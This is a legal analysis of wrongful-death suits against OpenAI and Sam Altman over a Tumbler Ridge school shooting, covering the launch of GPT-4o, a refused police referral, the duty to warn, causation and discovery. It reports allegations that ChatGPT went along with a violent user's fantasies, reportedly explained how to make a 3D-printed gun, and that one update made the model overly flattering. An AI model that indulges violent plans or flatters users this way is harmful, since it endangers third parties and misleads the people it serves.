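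Altman has won a similar fight before. In February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed trademark claims against him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but let the claim against the company continue, according to Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, too, has had claims based on his role at Meta dismissed in the Northern District, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The trademark rulings are imperfect guides to a case about deaths, because they don't involve the duty to avoid physically injuring people that was central to *Frances T.*

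### The launch decision under the rule

The launch allegations concern Altman's own acts. If he moved the release date, cut the testing and overruled staff who objected, he directed the conduct that the plaintiffs call negligent. He also had control, since he could have delayed the release. The families' injuries are physical. On these points, the complaint meets the requirements of the participation rule.

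It is less clear what danger he knew about. Employees who asked for more time might have told him only that the tests were incomplete, or they might have told him that GPT-4o encouraged people who talked about violence. The second warning would make his decision look far worse, because the rule depends on what he knew in May 2024. The plaintiffs don't have to show that he foresaw a school shooting in Canada. In *Frances T.*, the Supreme Court of California held that the association could have foreseen an attack on a resident even though the earlier crimes were burglaries and thefts. But the plaintiffs need to show more than a general possibility that an undertested product would hurt someone.

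Altman could also argue that he relied on advice. This would be a good defense if the people responsible for safety had told him that a week was enough. The allegation that he overruled staff is meant to defeat that defense, but it would succeed only if those staff knew more about the risks than those who agreed with him.

Participation is the easier part of the launch claim, and the plaintiffs may still lose on causation. Frances T. was attacked within hours of turning off her lights, but Van Rootselaar attacked the school 21 months after the launch, following many decisions by people other than Altman, including her own. The judges in *Frances T.* let a jury decide whether the link in that case was too remote. Judge Corley could do the same, but the link here is much more remote.

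### The referral decision under the rule

Whether Altman could be personally liable for the referral decision depends on which version of events is true. The table shows how the participation rule applies to each version. If a version meets the rule, he could be liable, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove the rest of their case.

| Version | What he did | What he knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
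| He decided | Rejected the recommendation to call the police | The account and the recommendation | Passes |
| He approved the refusal before the attack | Let it stand after he heard about it | Passes only if he knew why investigators wanted a referral | Passes if he knew |
| He approved the refusal after the attack | Nothing that could have affected the outcome | The facts, but too late | Fails |
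| He set the policy | Chose or approved the threshold for referrals | Threats in general, perhaps not this one | Uncertain |
| He only held the office | Nothing specific | Nothing shown | Fails |

The policy version is the hardest to judge. An executive who chooses a threshold has acted personally, and he could be negligent if he knew that it left serious threats unreported. But a threshold of "imminent and credible" danger is not obviously unreasonable, since a lower one would send more innocent people's private conversations to the police. Jason Kwon's statement that his own departments set the standards also suggests that Altman did not choose the threshold. To rely on this version, the plaintiffs would need evidence that Altman approved the threshold and had been told that serious threats were going unreported.

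Control is also harder to establish here than for the launch. Altman had no control over Van Rootselaar, who could open another account and did, but Altman presumably could have ordered someone to call the police. The directors in *Frances T.* didn't control the intruder either, but they controlled the lights. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's information was the equivalent of the lights, because nobody else who could have warned the police had read the chats. OpenAI can answer that the lights were on the association's property, and that the association was in effect the victim's landlord.

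OpenAI's main defense is that it had no duty to warn anyone. In its motion, the company says it lacks the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny. If Judge Corley agrees, the claim that Altman made the decision himself would probably fail too, because his knowledge would not by itself create a duty that the company didn't have.

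The plaintiffs face a further difficulty because the law distinguishes between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Chief Justice Rose Bird, who wrote separately in *Frances T.*, explained that a person who creates a new risk owes a duty of care to everyone he foreseeably endangers. Someone who fails to help usually owes no duty without a special relationship. Refusing to call the police is closer to failing to help, even if "overruled" sounds like an act, because it left the people of Tumbler Ridge no worse off than if OpenAI had never read the chats. The launch claim largely avoids this problem because releasing a product is plainly an act.

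Bird also thought that directors could take on a company's duty to protect someone. The company must first have such a duty, then pass it to the director, who must accept it and begin to carry it out. The argument here would be that OpenAI took on a duty when it started looking for violent users, and that Altman took responsibility for the hardest cases. But no one in Tumbler Ridge knew about this monitoring or relied on it, which makes it difficult to show that OpenAI had a duty.

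Even if Altman made the decision, he might have a defense. If investigators recommended a referral but the legal department told him the threat did not meet OpenAI's threshold, he would have followed one group of experts over another, and the plaintiffs would have to show that this was clearly unreasonable. *Kadisha* would help the plaintiffs if he had read the worst chats himself, because he couldn't rely on a reassuring summary. A judge would normally leave that question until after discovery.

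### The best case for each side

The plaintiffs' best argument combines the two decisions. They can say that Altman rushed out a product that made a dangerous user more dangerous, so OpenAI was not a bystander when its staff noticed her. A person who helps create a danger may have to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. If a dozen employees then urged calling the police, it would be reasonable to infer that the dispute reached Altman within the next eight months. OpenAI holds the messages that would show whether it did. On this view, the plaintiffs have described someone like the sawmill president in *Dwyer*, and it would be unfair to dismiss the claims against Altman before anyone has searched his messages.

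This argument is weakest where it infers Altman's knowledge from a dispute among employees. In *Dwyer*, the manager spoke to the president. Here the plaintiffs have given different accounts of who rejected the referral. Altman's lawyers can argue these are guesses about whoever was in charge, which the court rejected in *Iqbal*. They can add that if setting a launch date were enough, an executive who chose a deadline could be personally liable for almost any later misuse of the product.

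Altman has the stronger argument on the referral decision, at least on the allegations reported so far. That could change if the plaintiffs identify a meeting or message in which he overruled the safety team.

The plaintiffs have the better argument on whether Altman took part in the launch decision. His attempt to get that claim dismissed is therefore more likely to depend on whether his haste could have caused a shooting so much later. If the launch claim survives, he would stay in the case even if the judge rejected the referral claim against him. The plaintiffs could then question him under oath about both decisions, as long as the referral remained an issue in the case against OpenAI.

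## The nine claims and what each would need from Altman

The complaint in *M.G. v. Altman* makes nine claims, all against both Altman and the three OpenAI entities. They cover the failure to tell the police, OpenAI's monitoring of its users, the shooter's access to ChatGPT, the help she allegedly got, the chatbot's design and warnings, and unfair business practices. Families of the dead also sue for wrongful death, which lets relatives recover for a death if they prove that one of the other wrongs caused it.

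Assuming California law applies, the negligent design claim fits Altman's alleged conduct best, because he allegedly made the launch decision himself. The claim about not reporting the shooter to police requires proof that he knew about her and a legal duty to report her, which the Supreme Court of California has never placed on a technology company. Most of the other claims would be hard to prove against any individual executive.

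### The duty to tell the police

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it and an injury caused by that failure. Duty is the hard part here, because California does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain him. The police held him briefly, decided he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Poddar killed Tarasoff about two months later.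 No one had warned her or her parents.

The court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The court let the parents pursue their claims against Powelson as well as Moore.

The ruling on Powelson is useful to the plaintiffs, who accuse Altman of overruling the people who had assessed the danger. But Powelson ran the department that was treating Poddar. The campus police knew about the threat and had questioned Poddar, but the court rejected the failure-to-warn claim against them because they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. OpenAI can argue that its position was closer to that of the police than to Moore's.

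Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the court refused to extend the duty to a threat with no specific target. The county had released a juvenile offender to his mother although he had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood. He killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, and it doubted that a warning would have helped much.

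*Thompson* is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because the threats that Van Rootselaar allegedly typed in the spring of 2025 named no victim either. The plaintiffs can answer that the police would have had eight months to look into her and her access to guns, rather than the one day in *Thompson*.

California's legislature has since narrowed the therapist's duty. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

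In their motion to dismiss, OpenAI and Altman say the therapist's duty does not apply to them. McIntyre quotes their argument that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law." Mark Stacey had already argued in his October 29 filing that the company had a comparable duty because some people, including the shooter, treated the chatbot as a kind of therapist.

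The lack of a license probably isn't a complete answer. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a UCLA student with a history of delusions stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. The California Supreme Court held that a university has a special relationship with its students during class and must take reasonable steps to protect them from foreseeable violence. The court based that duty on the students' dependence on the university and the university's control over the classroom.

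However, Rosen was one of the students the university had to protect, whereas OpenAI had no relationship with the people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. The plaintiffs therefore have to rely on OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar, and courts usually look for some ability to control the dangerous person. OpenAI could and did close her account but had little other control over her.

The plaintiffs can't get around this by arguing that the danger was obvious and a phone call would have been easy. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The court said that judges must find a special relationship or some other source of a duty to protect before they consider how foreseeable the harm was and how burdensome prevention would be. Those considerations can limit a duty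 but not create one. The court held that the Olympic Committee had no duty to the athletes.

Altman's comments on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, a month after OpenAI closed the shooter's account, support part of Stacey's argument. He said that people, especially young people, used ChatGPT as a therapist, and he worried that the law did not keep those conversations confidential. He evidently understood by then how some people used the product. But he was speaking about users in general, and his concern for their privacy is also a reason not to report them readily.

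OpenAI has taken a similar position on the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a Florida federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge because OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and discussed calling the police.

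If Judge Corley finds a duty, the plaintiffs still have to connect Altman to the breach. Under the participation rule, that connection depends on what he knew about the account and when he knew it.

### Monitoring users and giving them access

The claim of negligent undertaking offers another source of duty. A person who had no obligation to help can acquire one by starting to help and doing it badly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the Supreme Court of California held that a plaintiff must prove that the defendant took on a service for someone else, that he should have recognized it as necessary to protect third parties, and that he performed it carelessly and caused physical harm. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the victims, or that somebody relied on him.

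OpenAI did look for dangerous users. In an August 2025 blog post, the company said it sent human reviewers conversations about plans to hurt others and might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Jason Kwon told Bond that the teams responsible worked with mental-health, behavioral and law-enforcement experts to inform the company's policies.

The last part of the test is the hardest to meet. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge is known to have relied on OpenAI's monitoring, and the RCMP had not handed its work over to the company. The plaintiffs could argue that closing the account made things worse, because OpenAI lost sight of a user it had just identified as dangerous. But she opened another account with OpenAI, which weakens that argument.

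Even if OpenAI took on this duty, the claim against Altman requires that he took on some part of it himself. The plaintiffs come closest to alleging that when they say he approves referrals, which is disputed. His public promises to do better came after the attack, so they can't show that he had accepted the responsibility in June 2025.

Negligent entrustment fits less well. It usually concerns someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk or incompetent. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owned or controlled a dangerous thing, let an unfit person use it when he knew or should have known she was unfit, and thereby caused the injury.

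The plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT is the dangerous thing and that an account is permission to use it. But OpenAI banned the shooter's first account after its staff reviewed it, and says it did not know about her second. The plaintiffs could reply that it should have known, since a ban does little if the user can sign up again. Altman did not personally give her either account, and nobody has said that he knew she was back. She also carried out the attack with guns, so the plaintiffs would have to explain how her use of ChatGPT caused the injuries.

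### Aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting is the most serious accusation in the complaint, and it requires the most knowledge. Under *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California Court of Appeal decision, a defendant must have known about the specific wrong and substantially helped it happen. In that case, a bankruptcy trustee accused several banks of helping insiders steal from a company. He alleged that the banks knew the insiders were doing something wrongful or illegal, and the court found that too vague.

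Altman would therefore need to have known that Van Rootselaar was going to attack people, not just that her account had alarmed the staff. Even the investigators may not have known this in June 2025. They allegedly saw a credible threat, but nothing public indicates that they identified a plan to attack the school in Tumbler Ridge.

The plaintiffs also need to identify what Altman did to help. Silence usually doesn't count as help unless the defendant had a duty to speak. In *Fiol v. Doellstedt* (1996), an employee said that a manager had sexually harassed her and that the manager's supervisor had done nothing about it. The Court of Appeal held that a supervisor does not aid and abet harassment just by knowing about it and failing to stop it. The accusation that Altman knew about a threat and didn't tell the police is close to the one in that case.

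The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that they had not knowingly and substantially helped with the attack by serving the group's members like any other users and failing to remove them. It was interpreting a federal terrorism law, but it relied on ordinary principles of aiding and abetting.

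The plaintiffs have a stronger argument that OpenAI helped Van Rootselaar through ChatGPT's replies than through silence, since the social networks in *Taamneh* only carried what the group's members wrote. If ChatGPT advised her on an attack, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's product actively assisted her. But a chatbot produces its replies automatically, so they would still need to show that somebody at OpenAI knew what was happening. For this claim to reach Altman, they would need to show that he knew about her plan and then did something that helped her carry it out, and nobody has publicly described such an act.

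### Design and warnings

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that went along with violent users (the design claims) and of not telling people about that danger (the warning claims). Both kinds of claim can be brought in negligence or in strict liability. In negligence, the plaintiffs must prove that a defendant was careless. In strict liability, they need only prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, however careful the defendant was.

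Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. California has allowed bystanders to bring design-defect claims since 1969, so it doesn't matter that Maya Gebala wasn't the one using ChatGPT.

It matters whether ChatGPT is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guidebook to identify wild mushrooms. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to apply strict liability to the information in the book. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's replies are like that information. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a middle course in suits over teenagers' use of social media, asking whether each challenged feature resembled a physical product. Under that approach, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would do better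 if they challenge how OpenAI built ChatGPT to respond rather than the ideas in a particular response.

Strict liability is also difficult to apply to Altman personally. California applies it to manufacturers, distributors, retailers and others in the supply chain because they profit from the product and can spread the cost of injuries among its buyers. An executive of the manufacturer does not ordinarily sell the product himself.

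The plaintiffs could rely on *Bay Summit Community Assn. v. Shell Oil* (1996), a case about leaking plastic plumbing. The Court of Appeal said that a company outside the usual chain of distribution could be strictly liable if it benefited financially and directly from the sale, played a necessary part in bringing the product to market, and had substantial influence over how others made or distributed it. Altman plausibly meets the last two conditions. The first is harder to establish, because he told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The plaintiffs would need to show that this had changed by the launch a year later, or that he benefited directly in some other financial way. Even then, Judge Corley would have to apply a test for companies to a company's employee.

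The negligent design claim doesn't require Altman to count as a seller. It depends on whether he was careless, and the launch allegations describe his own conduct. OpenAI told The Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, although it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The warning claims have a different weakness, since a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Van Rootselaar allegedly wanted violent material, so telling her that ChatGPT might encourage violent thoughts would probably not have stopped her. A warning to parents seems more useful, but the plaintiffs would have to show that someone close to her would have seen it and acted. The main allegations about Altman concern testing and timing, so the plaintiffs would also need evidence that he helped decide what OpenAI told its users.

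### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices by individuals as well as companies. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a case about lottery promoters who used Visa's logo, the Court of Appeal explained that a defendant is liable only for practices in which he personally took part and over which he had control. Altman's alleged control of the launch might meet that test, but his job title alone would not.

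But this claim could cost him very little. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the Supreme Court of California confirmed in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that private plaintiffs can't recover damages. They can obtain only restitution, which is the return of money or property that the defendant took from them, and court orders to stop or change a practice. The victims didn't pay Altman anything. The law also provides for civil penalties, but only in cases that California's public prosecutors bring, so the attorney general of British Columbia can't collect them.

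A court could order Altman to change how OpenAI handles violent threats. It could achieve nearly the same result by ordering only OpenAI to do so, since a federal injunction against a company also binds officers who know about it. The claim is therefore more useful for changing OpenAI's conduct than for holding Altman responsible.

### The First Amendment and Section 230

The defendants filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), though some outlets treated it as new in December. Its two main arguments, on the duty to warn and the First Amendment, apply to both Altman and the company. According to EconoTimes, the motion also denies that Altman was involved in the referral decision, which is the only reported argument for him alone.

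The defense has good reason to focus on arguments that could end the case for everyone. Arguing at length that Altman had little involvement in the decision would also raise the question of who was involved, which the company may prefer to avoid.

According to McIntyre, the defendants want chatbot conversations to have the same protection as books and video games. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling violent games to minors, so the comparison helps OpenAI if a chatbot's output counts as speech. On the day of the April filings, Miller (2026) wrote in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the cases could let US courts settle whether it does.

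OpenAI can't yet count on winning with a free-speech defense. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, considered the same defense in a suit over a teenager's suicide against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Even protected forms of expression can lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed its instructions. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and neither OpenAI nor Altman has made a comparable concession.

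The First Amendment is a better defense to the design claims than to the claim over not reporting a user to the police. If the design claims punish OpenAI for what ChatGPT wrote, and those words are protected, the claims against Altman for releasing ChatGPT would also be at risk. But the decision not to report a user was not something ChatGPT wrote. The defendants could object that a duty to report would discourage people from speaking freely to chatbots, though therapists already have a limited duty of this kind.

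News accounts of the motion mention no defense under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. That defense would fit ChatGPT poorly, because OpenAI's own system writes the replies. Altman said at the 2023 Senate hearing that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. The law also doesn't clearly cover the failure to call the police. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that a modeling website had failed to warn users about two rapists who were using it to find victims.

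### Whether Altman's decisions caused the attack

The plaintiffs must also prove that what Altman did was a substantial factor in causing their injuries, though it doesn't have to be the only one. A shooter's deliberate crime doesn't automatically excuse a careless person who made it easier, provided the crime was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. But the claim ordinarily fails if the same injuries would have happened anyway.

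The claim about the launch decision depends a good deal on which model Van Rootselaar was using. The complaints focus on GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed that model repeatedly after May 2024. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. That was around the time Van Rootselaar allegedly told ChatGPT about her fantasies of a mass casualty attack. If an update made GPT-4o more willing to indulge her, a longer test of the original version might not have caught the problem.

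In August 2025 OpenAI made its new GPT-5 model the default in ChatGPT, but it soon let paying users switch back to GPT-4o. It had trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest. Bot Mutiny, summarizing OpenAI's account of the chats, reports that Van Rootselaar received a string of these responses before she complained about the newer versions in the fall, and that she said she would use another AI model. So she was probably talking to a newer model for at least part of that time. The complete chat logs may show which one.

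OpenAI can also use her remark about another AI model to argue that a safer GPT-4o would have made no difference, because she could have got the same replies from a competitor's chatbot. The plaintiffs can point out that she was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack. They may also be able to show that GPT-4o had already strengthened her violent ideas by the fall, in which case switching to another service would not have undone the harm.

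OpenAI's figures on the chats are similarly ambiguous. The drop of more than 90 percent in her use is the company's best evidence on causation, because it would mean that ChatGPT played a much smaller part in her life in the last months before the attack. It doesn't help much with the referral decision, which depends on what OpenAI knew in June. The 1,800 or more refusals may even help the plaintiffs on that point, since so many refusals were plenty of signs that something was wrong. The strength of those signs depends on how many refusals came before the ban and how many concerned violence.

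The content of the other replies matters more than their number. Citing Mother Jones, IT之家 reports that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to make a 3D-printed gun. That would be powerful evidence if she had used such a gun at the school. Without that link, it would show that the safeguards failed but not that this failure contributed to the deaths.

The referral decision was about 13 months closer to the attack, and here causation depends on what the police would have done with a tip. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had already been to the home several times over mental-health concerns. About two years earlier, they had also seized guns there, which they later returned to the lawful owner.

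OpenAI can use this history to argue that one more report would have changed nothing. It hinted at this argument when it asked to move the cases to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company said much of the evidence on causation was in British Columbia, along with the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials. It added that the suits would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices."

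The same history also supports the plaintiffs. Officers who had already taken guns from the house had more reason than most to take a new report seriously. Canadian law lets the police seek a warrant to seize weapons from someone who may be dangerous, and British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets them take someone to a doctor if she appears to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger others. If the chats were as alarming as the plaintiffs say, the police might have done either. But to prevent the attack, they would have had to keep her away from guns for eight months, and they had returned the guns once before. The Province's claim that a single call could have prevented the attack is plausible, but it is harder to prove that a call probably would have.

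If Altman rejected the referral in June 2025, causation would be the same for him as for OpenAI. The later he learned of the account, the harder causation would be to prove, because the police would have had less time to act. For the launch, he has stronger causation arguments than OpenAI, since the company also answers for every later update and decision.

The table ranks the claims by how well the public allegations support each one against Altman personally, not by how likely each is to succeed against OpenAI.

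| Rank | Claim | What could connect Altman to it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligent design | He allegedly set the launch date, cut testing and overruled staff | Causation over 21 months of updates and new models |
| 2 | Failure to tell the police | He allegedly rejected a referral or approved the refusal | No clear duty, and little evidence that he knew about the account |
| 3 | Negligent failure to warn about the product | He may have known about risks from the shortened testing | No specific allegation about his part in the warnings, and a warning may not have helped |
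| 4 | Unfair competition | He allegedly controlled the launch | No damages, and an order against OpenAI would do nearly as much |
| 5 | Strict liability for design and warnings | He influenced how the product reached the public | An officer is not ordinarily part of the chain of supply |
| 6 | Negligent undertaking | He allegedly approves referrals | He would have to have taken on the task himself, and nobody is known to have relied on it |
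| 7 | Aiding and abetting | He allegedly knew of the threat and kept silent | No sign that he knew of the planned attack, and silence is rarely help |
| 8 | Negligent entrustment | He ran the company that gave her access | He gave her nothing himself, and OpenAI says it did not know about the second account |

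## What changes in the case when the chief executive is a party

OpenAI would ordinarily owe damages for any wrong Sam Altman committed as chief executive, so the plaintiffs don't need to sue him to collect. Suing him gives them the right to sworn answers from him, makes it harder for his lawyers to block a deposition (questioning under oath before trial), and may push the company toward a settlement. But they could lose the claim against him at the start. Naming him has less effect on which country's courts hear the cases, since OpenAI is also based in San Francisco.

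Maya Gebala's family had already made much the same allegations without suing Altman. According to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, the suit her mother filed in British Columbia alleged that OpenAI knew the shooter had long been planning a mass-casualty attack and did nothing. Her lawyers could make that claim without saying which executive knew.

### Getting evidence from Altman

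In federal court, some ways of gathering evidence work only against parties. Plaintiffs can send a defendant up to 25 written questions, which he must answer under oath, and requests for admission, which are statements he must admit or deny. If he ignores a request for 30 days, the court treats the statement as admitted. The plaintiffs could ask Altman to admit, for example, that he knew before February 10, 2026, that investigators wanted to call the police. His lawyers would word his answers as narrowly as they could, but a flat denial would still commit him to a position that internal messages might contradict.

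The table compares what the plaintiffs could get from Altman as a defendant with what they could get if Judge Corley dismissed him and kept OpenAI in the case.

| Method | Altman is a defendant | Only OpenAI is a defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | He answers under oath | OpenAI answers with the information available to it, including from its executives |
| Requests for admission | He admits or denies | Only OpenAI admits or denies |
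| Documents | The plaintiffs can ask him directly, including for messages on his own phone | OpenAI hands over company records, and a subpoena can reach his own |
| Deposition | He would have trouble avoiding one | The judge may make the plaintiffs question other people first |
| Testimony at trial | The plaintiffs can call him | A subpoena can still compel him, because he lives in San Francisco |

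Most of the useful evidence would therefore remain available without him. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give newspapers and authors parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal. The order was against the company, even though the journal was Brockman's own. People who have left OpenAI may also have to hand over their papers. In Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move toward for-profit status, a judge made the co-founder Ilya Sutskever produce a memo about Brockman that the board had reviewed before it fired Altman in 2023, according to MLex (2025). In both disputes, though, the other side knew which document it wanted, and nobody has publicly identified a comparable document about Altman and the shooter's account.

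The plaintiffs could also require OpenAI to choose a witness to testify on its behalf about how it made the referral decision. The company would have to prepare the witness to answer questions about the decision, even if the witness wasn't there when it was made. This may be the quickest way to find out who made the decision, and the plaintiffs could do it even if Altman were not a defendant.

### The apex doctrine

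Courts often shield top executives from depositions under the apex doctrine, because a plaintiff could otherwise harass a company by demanding to depose its chief executive in every lawsuit. Judges in the Northern District of California generally ask whether the executive has first-hand knowledge that other witnesses lack, and whether the plaintiff has tried less intrusive methods. In *Apple v. Samsung* (2012), a judge in that district let Apple question some of Samsung's senior executives but not others. The executive has to ask for this protection, and judges rarely forbid a deposition altogether.

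An executive's protection from questioning is much weaker when he is sued over his own acts. Other people can testify about what they told Altman, but only he can testify about what he understood and why he acted as he did. He would also look unreasonable if he denied taking part in the referral decision and then refused to answer questions about it.

If Judge Corley dismissed the claims against Altman, the plaintiffs would probably have to start by deposing Jason Kwon, Chris Lehane and the employees who reviewed the account. They could then ask to depose Altman if one of those witnesses said the dispute had reached him. If they all said it hadn't, a judge might well refuse, or allow only an hour or two. The plaintiffs would have a better case for questioning him about GPT-4o, assuming the launch claim against OpenAI survived, because he allegedly set the release date himself.

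### What the public would see

The evidence that parties exchange usually stays private until someone files it in court. Anyone who then wants to keep it secret has to justify doing so, and Judge Corley's December 3 order on the shooter's chat logs suggests that OpenAI and Altman would find that hard.

They gave three reasons for sealing the logs: the RCMP's criminal investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' communications. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge found that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. The RCMP had not asked for sealing, and the Province opposed it. No one in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for more than a month. The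 judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny, she found that the company had also failed to show that it couldn't consent to disclosure itself.

She let the plaintiffs redact operational guidance on making weapons or explosives and references to living third parties, but rejected their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

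The order left the complete logs under seal while the parties worked out a narrower proposal. Bot Mutiny reports that the parties had seven days to confer and 14 to file a new sealing motion, but The Canadian Press reports that they had 14 days to meet. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, had asked to intervene to unseal records, but the judge denied that request as moot.

None of this concerned Altman's emails. OpenAI would have a stronger argument for sealing technical details of how it detects dangerous users than for sealing a message that would merely embarrass its chief executive, because publishing those details could help people avoid detection.

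### Settlement and the joint defense

The chance that Altman's testimony will become public should give OpenAI some reason to settle. Facebook agreed in August 2022 to settle a privacy suit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a few weeks before Mark Zuckerberg was due to be deposed. The timing may have been a coincidence, but plaintiffs' lawyers hope for this kind of result.

Naming Altman has not yet produced a settlement in the Tumbler Ridge cases. He had been a defendant for about four months when Premier David Eby called OpenAI's withdrawal from the failed mediation inexcusable and disgraceful, according to the Winnipeg Free Press. Any settlement would probably cover Altman as well, because the company would have little reason to pay the plaintiffs and leave its chief executive in court.

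Some plaintiffs may care more about getting an answer from Altman than about pressure, because a verdict against OpenAI alone might never establish what he knew.

For now, Altman and OpenAI have good reason to defend the cases together. Both say they had no duty to warn the police, and the reported denial that Altman took part in the referral decision helps both. Their interests could diverge once witnesses testify. Altman's simplest defense is that nobody told him about the account. That might clear him, but it could make OpenAI look worse, because a jury might ask why a dispute over a possible shooter never reached its chief executive.

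He could instead say that he relied on the legal department. To prove it, he might need to disclose confidential advice from OpenAI's lawyers. The US Supreme Court held in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985) that a company's current management decides whether to give up that confidentiality. Altman leads OpenAI's management, but he would have to decide in the company's interest, not his own. Disclosing helpful advice could also force the company to disclose unhelpful advice on the same subject.

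In California, one law firm can represent both defendants if they give informed written consent. The firm would have a problem if one client's best defense damaged the other. Nothing public suggests that this has happened.

### The risk of losing early

A weak personal claim against Altman can hurt a strong case against OpenAI. If Judge Corley finds that the allegations about him are guesswork, many people will read that as a ruling that he did nothing wrong, although she would have decided only that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged enough. OpenAI's lawyers could also more easily portray the rest of the case as speculation.

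Altman's dismissal need not be permanent. Federal judges usually let plaintiffs fix a complaint, though these plaintiffs have already amended theirs once. If the judge dismissed him without prejudice, meaning they could sue him again, they could ask to bring him back into the case after finding new evidence.

The plaintiffs could have sued OpenAI alone and added Altman after reading the company's messages. California generally allows two years to sue over an injury or a death, which would have given most of them until February 2028, and injured children usually get longer. Waiting would have been safer for the allegations about the referral decision, because the plaintiffs' accounts of Altman's role in it have changed so much. But they would have had to rely on OpenAI to produce the evidence in time and on the judge to allow a new defendant late in the case. The launch allegations were specific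 enough to justify naming him from the start.

### Where the cases should be heard

OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia. It filed its first reported motion on September 2, according to MLex, and by September 18 it had filed dozens, according to Weichel. The motions rely on forum non conveniens, the doctrine that lets a court dismiss a case that another country's courts are better suited to hear.

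The leading case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981). A small plane crashed in Scotland, killing six people, all Scottish. The families' representative sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted that she did so because American law was more favorable. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. It said that less favorable law abroad should ordinarily carry little weight, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it amounts to no remedy. It also said that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than an American's choice to sue at home.

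The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires a defendant to show first that the other country has an adequate court that can hear the claims against the defendants, and then that the balance of private and public interests favors that court. The private interests include where the parties, witnesses and documents are, and whether a court can compel unwilling witnesses to testify. The public interests include each place's stake in the dispute and which law applies.

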